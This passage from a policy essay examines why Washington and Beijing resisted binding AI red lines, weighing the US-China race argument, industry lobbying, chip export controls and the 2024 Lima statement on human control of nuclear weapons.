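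Kratsios did not mention China. He argued that a good future with AI depends on the freedom of citizens and the sovereignty of nations, not on "bureaucratic management". He said too much regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also called a fixation on "so-called existential risk" a danger to progress. He did not respond to Bengio's point about verification. That omission is weak evidence by itself, because delegates usually read prepared statements, but a government that held back only out of distrust would have had good reason to discuss inspections.

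He repeated the position at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, again objecting to "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

Where the Action Plan links international bodies to the rivalry with China, it mainly treats the rivalry as a reason to take part in them. The law firm Steptoe quotes the plan's complaint that such bodies have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. Steptoe also reads the plan as a warning that China may fill the gap if the United States stays away. The administration's dislike of regulation therefore discouraged it from working with these bodies, even as competition with China encouraged it to do so.

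Two further observations suggest that the dislike of international authority was sincere and did not depend on the rivalry. First, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States alone pushed back at the UN meetings of September 2025, and that Kratsios sounded sceptical even of voluntary compacts. A voluntary compact takes away no capability, so fear of falling behind is a poor reason to refuse one. Second, the American position had changed. The Stimson Center, another think tank, noted that Kratsios struck a different tone from earlier American statements to the Council. The Biden administration had competed with China just as openly, yet the two governments backed each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024. The rivalry existed under both presidents, so it can't explain the change. But neither resolution was binding,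 so this comparison gives no reason to think that Biden would have signed a treaty.

American officials also wanted to protect the industry for its own sake. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", Global Government Forum reported. A government could hold this view even if China had no AI companies. Chinese competition makes it more persuasive, because investment and customers that American firms lose may go to Chinese ones.

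### Beijing's support for UN rules and its suspicion of a slowdown

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, addressed the Security Council just before Kratsios and took nearly the opposite position on the UN, saying he wanted it to play the central role in governing AI. He said AI must remain under human control and states should prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. That comes close to endorsing a red line, but none of his four recommendations called for a treaty. He also wanted frameworks and standards to rest on "broad consensus", which would let a single major power hold them up.

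China had taken similar positions before. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI. China's action plan of July 2025 called for global coordination on risk testing, incident response and transparency, along with "respect for national sovereignty", according to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*. By contrast, the American plan of the same month emphasised enforcing chip controls and pressing allies to adopt matching restrictions or face penalties, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*.

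Because the United States rejected UN governance outright, China could support the UN with little risk of having to accept or refuse a specific prohibition. Doing so also appealed to the many developing countries that want a say over AI. Ma's speech is therefore decent evidence that China did not share Kratsios's objection to international authority, but weak evidence that it would have signed a ban.

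On 14 September 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay of that month. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, and called for its "open and inclusive development", as reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had called for a slowdown, but he had also warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and demanded that the US keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. Guo may have been rejecting all of this together rather than the slowdown itself, and "fear-mongering" may refer to what Amodei wrote about China, about AI, or both.

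An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted by AP, described Amodei's essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A longer version of the AP report, published by KPBS under the same title, mentions an essay by a senior Chinese security official who accused "certain nations" of exploiting their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. In the same month, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly over the industry. China had made similar complaints before Amodei's essay. When Vance accused "some authoritarian regimes" in a Paris speech of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, Guo objected to "ideological lines" and to stretching the concept of national security, as reported in The Nation (Pakistan)'s *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development*.

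This suspicion differs from a fear that the United States would cheat. A slowdown may preserve the leader's advantage, so a country that is behind can lose even if inspections show that everyone is complying. Roussel and colleagues' Subversion case, in which only the laggard wants to race, is similar. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation, according to the American broadcaster VOA. If he is right, China had a motive to avoid any agreement that would preserve the US lead. Chinese officials had good reason to present that motive as a complaint about containment, since publicly admitting that China was behind and wanted to catch up would have sounded weaker.

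Lizzi C. Lee, a China analyst quoted by AP, said both countries want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

China's promotion of open AI gave it another reason to dislike a general slowdown. On the weekend Amodei's essay appeared, Xi was in New Delhi for a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. He proposed an initiative on open-source AI there and said China would lead in setting up an open-source community for the group, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). Sharing models wins China influence, but it also meets a demand from poorer countries, which would want access even if the United States and China were on good terms.

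Beijing remained willing to talk to Washington about AI. On 28 September, after Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue, Guo called such talks an "important pathway" for global governance and repeated that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### Graded risk levels instead of a red line

One Chinese objection concerns the form of the rule. In a September 2026 article, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) preferred graded risk levels to an abstract red line. CICIR, a Beijing research institute, has close ties to the Ministry of State Security, so Liu's views are likely to reach officials, but he does not speak for the government.

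Under a graded system, regulators sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and impose stricter duties at each level. For example, if a model shows some ability to copy itself to other computers, the developer might have to add monitoring at one level, restrict access at the next and stop only at the highest. A red line against self-replication would require the developer to stop once the model crosses it, so the developer's obligation depends on where the line is and who decides.

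This objection is a serious one for the Global Call, because the campaign did not define its red lines. But a graded system can still include bans. The EU's AI Act sorts applications by risk and bans those in the highest category. Other governments could write red lines into a graded system in the same way, or avoid them by leaving the top level empty.

The preference also fits earlier Chinese policy, since the 2023 initiative proposed testing AI by level of risk and managing it in tiers. In an article that AP cites, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". Managing risks may appeal partly because it allows AI development to continue.

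### Which reasons depend on the rivalry

The table sorts the stated reasons by whether a government would still have them if it had no rival in AI.

| Reason | Washington | Beijing | Would it remain without a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind | Trump: no rules that leave the country in "a deep second position" | Not stated openly, but implied by complaints about American controls | No |
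| Suspicion of the other side's motives | Trump: only China is happy about the campaign against AI | Global Times: Amodei's proposal is a plan for containment | No |
| Objection to international authority | Kratsios: total rejection of centralised control | Ma: a central UN role, but based on broad consensus | Yes |
| Fear of burdening industry | Vance: too much regulation could kill the industry | Guo: development should be open and inclusive | Yes, though competition strengthens it |
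| Doubt that a fixed line can be drawn | Not prominent | Liu: graded risk levels are better | Yes |
| Doubt that the danger is serious | Trump: a "hoax"; Kratsios: "so-called existential risk" | Possibly Guo's "fear-mongering" | Yes |

Fear of falling behind and suspicion of the other side's motives are reasons that come from the rivalry. The other reasons don't, and in Washington they were probably enough to rule out a treaty. If China had no AI industry, Kratsios could have given the same speech to the Security Council, and Trump could still have called the danger a hoax. Fear of China might have been enough too, but this administration would probably not have signed binding red lines even if the rivalry had ended.

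The rivalry looks more important in Beijing's case. Most of its complaints were about American attempts to hold it back, and would no longer apply if those attempts stopped. Beijing would still want consensus, access to AI and perhaps graded rules. Those preferences might have weakened or delayed a prohibition, but they are not obviously reasons to refuse one.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

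Officials choose their public reasons to influence an audience. Kratsios talked to diplomats about sovereignty and Trump talked to American voters about China, and each may have picked the argument most likely to persuade his listeners. Guo's briefings also reach developing countries whose support China wants.

In September, with the midterms ahead and many voters hostile to data centres, Trump rejected new guardrails and called their supporters conspirators. In November, after the Democrats had won, he said he didn't mind guardrails. China was no less of a rival by then, so domestic politics explains the shift better than rivalry does. He warned about China both times, which could mean that he really feared it or that it was the one argument he expected to work both before and after the election. Whether his administration gave up profitable chip sales is better evidence of that fear than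 how often he repeated the warning.

Defenders of the race explanation can reply that private accounts also point to fear of China, citing a January 2025 Axios report on officials in the outgoing Biden administration. The report makes it less likely that this fear was only a slogan of Trump's, since the two administrations disagreed about much else in AI policy. It is not conclusive, because officials who talk to reporters also choose what to reveal, and it is not evidence about Beijing, where such accounts are much rarer. It also raises a difficulty for the strong version of the explanation, because Biden's officials held this fear and still agreed with Beijing on the UN resolutions and the nuclear statement of 2024. The fear may still have kept them from signing anything binding.

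## Who promoted the race argument, and whether the two governments act on it

Since at least 2018, American technology companies have cited the race with China as a reason not to regulate them. Many stood to gain from the policies they wanted, which is a reason to doubt their sincerity, but they may still believe the argument. A government's sincerity is better judged by what it gives up for a belief, and the best record of this is Washington's decisions on whether to allow AI chip sales to China.

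### From China's 2017 plan to the 2026 midterms

Much of this history comes from *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu drew on it for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer in May 2026. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation has also funded some of the research groups that Liu says shaped the Biden administration's China policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Liu criticises these groups anyway, which counts in the article's favour. But the foundation focuses on catastrophic risks, and people worried about those risks often want the international cooperation that the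 race argument discourages.

American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

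Mark Zuckerberg used the race argument against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Facebook's handling of personal data. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that his notes also contained a reply in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument was therefore used on privacy and monopoly, which have little to do with AGI, well before officials worried about who would build AGI first.

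Defence contractors used the race argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. A national commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended in 2021 a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission as full of industry insiders.

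By 2023 senators were making the argument too. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values, and several senators then did the same. The witnesses had different concerns about China. Rijul Gupta, head of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's regulations, while a trade group told them that heavy regulation at home would give authoritarian countries an advantage.

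In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 used the race argument against the California bill, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His stated objection was that it selected models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was, so the veto is not good evidence that the China argument worked.

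OpenAI's March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal, Transformer reports. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and freedom to train its models on copyrighted material. It also warned that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked Washington to override such laws for frontier models. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Its supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China, Abiri notes.

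In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political action committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta launched two super PACs. As the 2026 midterms approached, the race argument spread to local disputes over data centres. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a theory, which experts called far-fetched, that Chinese propaganda was partly behind the opposition to them.

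Nearly all of this lobbying was against rules that would bind only American companies. Like Trump's objection to a slowdown, it does not apply in the same way to a red line that binds both countries. The lobbying may still have made a treaty less likely by making cooperation with China look disloyal. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI risk with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. But within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side, so the hostile rhetoric evidently didn't rule out contact.

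### Is China racing to AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks American officials who refuse limits for fear that China will build AGI first are mistaken about China's aims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. In September 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent.

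China's published plans mostly support the view that its government is not racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, is about spreading the technology through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. The government also has not tried to concentrate the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

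Spending also suggests that China has a different priority. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. The American companies' average of about $160 billion each is roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly rate. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming for AGI.

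But the spending gap is weak evidence about Chinese companies' ambitions, since Chan himself attributes part of it to American export controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have said they want to build AGI. The Chinese government could decide to back them.

Those who see a real race can also cite Xi Jinping. Abiri quotes his 2018 order that China occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the export controls, and Chan compares the country's push for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. China has a smaller budget than America, but its best models are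 only several months behind, or somewhat more.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee that heard Chan, argued at the same hearing that China's demand for American chips shows how much it wants to lead. He cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case, which would be the largest export control violation in US history, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. Smuggling on that scale shows that Chinese buyers badly want the chips, but not why, since ordinary AI services also need them.

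The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes one race between a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement to restrain the second. He is right that the superpowers are racing if the race is for chips, markets and military uses of AI, but there is little public evidence that Beijing is also racing to build AGI first. China also tends to release its best models for anyone to download, which fits poorly with a winner-takes-all race, although a company that is behind can gain users that way. Beijing debates policy in private, however, and could change its aims long before outsiders noticed.

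If Beijing doesn't expect AGI soon and isn't organising its policy around it, it would see a red line against superintelligence as a relatively small sacrifice. It would have more to lose from a rule that slowed ordinary AI development, where it is trying to catch up.

### Chip sales as a test of what Washington believes

According to the race argument, the first country to build AGI gains a permanent advantage, and Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. Every advanced chip they obtain would therefore make them faster. Even if a sale raised the chance of an American defeat by only one percentage point, the expected loss would be a hundredth of everything that depends on the outcome, which no export revenue could offset. Graylin disputes this view in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* and describes the race argument's policy as maximum acceleration at home and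 maximum denial of chips to Beijing.

The Biden administration acted on the race argument. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Several of the officials behind the controls came from research groups that worried about powerful AI, and key members of the administration became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared, according to Transformer. The policy was expensive for Nvidia, an American company. Chan told the committee that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it by 2025. Officials using China only as a pretext to help American business would not have chosen this policy.

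Trump's record is less consistent. In April 2025 his administration began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). A few months later the administration decided to let H20 sales resume, which angered many national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It also planned to take 15% of the revenue from chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In December Trump agreed to license the H200, a much more powerful chip, for sale to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite this decision as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in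 a race.

The administration responds that the United States wins by selling chips. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argued that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to help build a Chinese alternative and will remain dependent on American technology. Nvidia made a similar case. Lisa Su, chief executive of its competitor AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world.

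AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* helps explain the dispute by distinguishing military from economic victory. American officials have used the word "race" for both. A government that expects a war fought with AI should guard its best technology closely, while one that wants economic supremacy has reason to sell widely, because each customer strengthens its position.

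Chan's testimony offers some support to both sides of the chip dispute. He says the controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term, but have also pushed China to speed up its own chip industry, which may help it later. Which effect matters more depends much on when AGI arrives. If it is a few years away, a near-term delay could be decisive and China's new factories may come too late. If it is decades away or would give no lasting advantage, keeping China dependent on American chips could be worth more than delaying it. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", although Trump's officials do not all agree.

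That answer makes the chip sales reasonable, but it undermines one reason for refusing red lines. A government that thinks superintelligence is remote gives up little by agreeing not to build it. It might still refuse because it fears a vague ban would catch ordinary products, or because it objects to any international authority, but neither reason depends on the winner taking everything. The economic version of the race is a better reason to resist limits that would slow the sale and use of AI across the economy.

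In November 2026 the administration moved back towards denying China advanced chips. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A 2023 rule had banned exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but did not expressly cover renting. In 2025 the administration said it would not enforce new restrictions that could have limited such rentals.

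The new rule, which officials filed on 16 November and put into force three days later, extends the controls to remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power in US export law (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is low compared with the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that American companies are installing in their data centres. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, though many American customers are exempt.

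This rule is better evidence of fear than a speech, because American chipmakers could lose sales. But it requires a licence rather than banning the practice outright, so its effect depends on how many licences the government grants. The Commerce Department's export control agency announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of a split within the government. The administration also faced domestic pressure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that observers expected Congress to scrutinise its handling of chip diversion closely. The government had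 also left the rental market open for a long time, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were convinced that a Chinese lead would be intolerable.

### Abiri's argument that both countries lose

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether deregulation would make a country safer even if the race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that governments should give up safety oversight to win, and argues that this view depends on three false assumptions.

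The race argument first assumes that a lead will last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a country drops its safeguards for an advantage that disappears within months, the added danger outlasts the advantage. An advocate of racing could reply that a small gap makes every month more valuable, especially if the last step to AGI is decisive. Abiri's figures therefore weaken the case for racing much more in a long economic contest than in a winner-takes-all race.

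He also disputes that regulation slows companies much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that research on environmental law has generally found small effects on competitiveness. This argument is fair for testing or reporting requirements but weaker for red lines, because a company that has to stop building a certain kind of system can't make up the loss by complying efficiently.

The third assumption is that going faster makes a country safer overall. Abiri replies that deregulation would expose the country to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, later to biological weapons that small groups could obtain, and eventually to AGI that nobody controls. Many of these dangers cross borders, so each country's attempt to get ahead leaves both less safe. He calls this mutually assured deregulation. This is his strongest argument, and it remains strong even if the other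 two fail, but it can persuade only governments that take the dangers seriously, which Trump often did not.

Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing, although he warns that the evidence is circumstantial. A 2023 draft of China's rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before releasing a service. The final version dropped that general requirement, possibly because of competition, but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

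In his view, the race argument also reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". But most of his evidence concerns domestic law, where he finds that American politicians are reluctant to accept strict limits unless adversaries make comparable commitments. A binding red line would include such commitments, so at least some of the companies and politicians who warned about China should have welcomed one if they meant what they said.

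### Companies that asked for a slower pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow worldwide, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company had invoked China in its lobbying, supported him. Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. His new position was a marked change but is compatible with the earlier one, because in 2023 he was objecting to a pause by the United States alone.

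A year earlier, Amodei had said that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", Axios reported, and his 2026 essay still favoured export controls. Critics had already called it incoherent to support both these controls and a slowdown. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), published that August, pointed out that a global slowdown needs the cooperation of the country that Anthropic wants to deprive of advanced chips.

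Chip controls could support a slowdown by widening the American lead, which would make it less dangerous for the United States to slow down. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits it could verify. But China has even less reason to accept a slowdown while the United States also withholds the means of catching up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so chip controls are good for its business as well as for its stated aims.

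Other companies continued to favour speed. In August 2026 Zuckerberg, whose company had funded advertisements about the race, called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that only China would be happy about it. By then two of the leading AI companies were asking for restraint, so Trump was not simply repeating an industry-wide view.

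### Cause, pretext or both

Belief in a race helped shape policy under Biden, whose administration imposed export controls even though an American company lost much of a large market as a result. In domestic lobbying, the race was often a pretext, or at least a convenient extra argument, because the companies had ordinary commercial reasons to oppose the same rules. Facebook, for example, would have opposed being broken up even if China had no technology companies. Nvidia and Anthropic both said they wanted the United States to win, but Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China while Anthropic wanted to stop the sales, and each position suited the company that held it.

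Trump's conduct suggests both commercial interest and some fear of losing the race. He was willing to risk strengthening a rival for export revenue and market share, which is hard to explain if he believed that the loser would lose everything. But his administration kept other controls and added a strict one in November 2026. His conduct therefore only partly fits the prediction that a government which refuses limits out of fear will also avoid helping its rival.

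The belief that China is racing to AGI can block an agreement even if it is false. In a trust game, Washington will race if it expects Beijing to, whether or not it is right. Beijing then sees the United States racing and has a reason to follow. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the Bennett School of Public Policy's introduction to a collection of essays, similarly argues that the accuracy of the arms race idea matters less than its tendency to fulfil itself.

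Something like this has already happened with chips. Chan says American controls led Chinese leaders to put much more effort into their own chip industry, and American politicians now cite China's technological ambitions as a reason for further controls. The race argument may also have weakened supporters of safety in China. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, during a conference in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

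If the fear is sincere but mistaken, better information about China's AI projects could reduce it and might make a treaty possible. Information would do much less to persuade a company that mentions China because it does not want regulation.

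## From the Geneva talks to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, so rivalry evidently did not rule out every agreement about AI. How much this counts against the rivalry explanation depends on what the two governments gave up and why they took more than a year to agree on one sentence.

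### Woodside and Geneva

The idea came from the United States. It had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons, and China's military had not, as the AI expert Paul Scharre pointed out in Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested a similar rule for the nuclear powers, covering "command, control and deployment", according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

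Biden and Xi met that November in Woodside, California. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". The readout contains nothing on AI and nuclear weapons. The Chinese side confirmed the plan in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a "modest deliverable" and noted that neither government had explained what form the talks would take.

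The United States and China held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Beforehand, an American official ruled out bargaining over the subject that mattered most to China, telling reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The American agenda included each country's approach to AI risks, principles of AI safety and the role of international governance. When reporters asked whether the two countries would pledge not to use AI in the command of their nuclear arsenals, officials declined to prejudge any specific topic, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024).

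Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. They then turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

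Sullivan is American, as is the only Geneva participant the newspaper named, so this may be one side's memory of the meeting. But China's account matches it on the export controls. The Chinese delegation took "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI, according to a translation by Geopolitechs, in which China also acknowledges that AI poses risks. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). They did not specify the misuse, according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024).

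Neither government announced an agreement after the Geneva talks. Harjani (2024), in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, wrote a week later that the talks were between mid-level officials and had not aimed at a substantive outcome. The published lists of participants also suggest that nobody expected a deal on nuclear forces, because they include a Chinese economic planning agency and the US Department of Commerce but neither country's defence ministry. Even so, Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says that both sides identified areas of risk that needed further work.

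Chinese officials in Geneva objected that runaway AI was only a theoretical danger and that American proposals were traps. The first objection would give China little reason to limit AI even without a rival, while the second concerns American motives. Sullivan thinks the officials sincerely saw the danger as abstract, since they were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans and cared more about spreading AI through the economy.

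Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claims. He argues that China does not trail the United States by choice, because the heads of leading Chinese AI companies have complained openly about their lack of computing power. But his evidence is from 2026 and concerns companies, while the officials in Geneva came from ministries and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Those officials may really have thought less about AGI than the companies did.

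### From resistance to agreement

For several months after Geneva, China seemed unwilling to endorse human control. In June Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation, said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that every country should sign up to this. The Washington Times (2024) reported that China did not agree and, at Geneva, had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. The newspaper was paraphrasing, however, and does not quote Chhabra saying that China rejected limits. The Chinese delegation may have refused or simply avoided the question.

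In August Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). Wang also urged the United States to end its "suppression" of China in trade and technology. China then declined to sign the text of a summit on military AI in Seoul. A reporter later described that text to Sullivan as ruling out AI in nuclear launches.

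Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House published its account as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and, about three and a half hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

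| Subject | US readout | First Chinese readout | Later Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same, but with "stressed" for "affirmed" | The same as the US readout |
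| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The later overview lists all three points among the "common understandings" from the meeting, although the first Chinese readout could give the impression that Beijing accepted the nuclear sentence and nothing else on AI risk. The nuclear sentence is in all three documents in almost the same English words, which suggests that diplomats had settled the wording in advance. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* that the two countries had never made such a declaration before.

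### What the sentence covers

The Lima sentence mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but some news reports made the agreement sound broader. One was Nover's 2024 article, titled *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The Los Angeles Times later described the agreement as one to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which also includes the sensors, computers and communications that inform a leader's decision and carry it out.

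AI errors could cause a nuclear war without clearly contradicting the Lima statement, as long as a human made the decision to strike. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and wrongly concludes that missiles are on their way. A second system recommends an immediate strike on targets that a third has selected. The president has a few minutes, trusts the machines and gives the order. The statement does not define human control, so it does not establish how much time or independent information the president needs.

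The statement therefore omits early warning, targeting and decision support, which pose many of the more immediate dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists concerns that AI could shorten the time humans have to decide, and that automated target detection could make a state doubt whether its weapons would survive a first strike. Chinese military writers share the second concern, according to The Washington Times, because AI can process sensor data to track mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea. States have since voted at the UN on AI in nuclear command more broadly.

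U.S. aims also included a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and an exchange of information on how each side tests and evaluates its systems, The Washington Times reported, but the Lima meeting produced neither.

The Lima statement has no legal force, because the presidents signed no treaty and a readout is only a government's summary of a meeting. By affirming a need, it states an opinion, whereas a red line would commit each government not to do something. The statement also provides no way to check compliance, which would be difficult anyway because an inspector would have to examine launch procedures that both countries keep secret. Sullivan makes a similar point about AI in general in his 2026 essay, where he contrasts counting missiles with counting algorithms and discovering everything an algorithm can do.

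### Did China give anything up?

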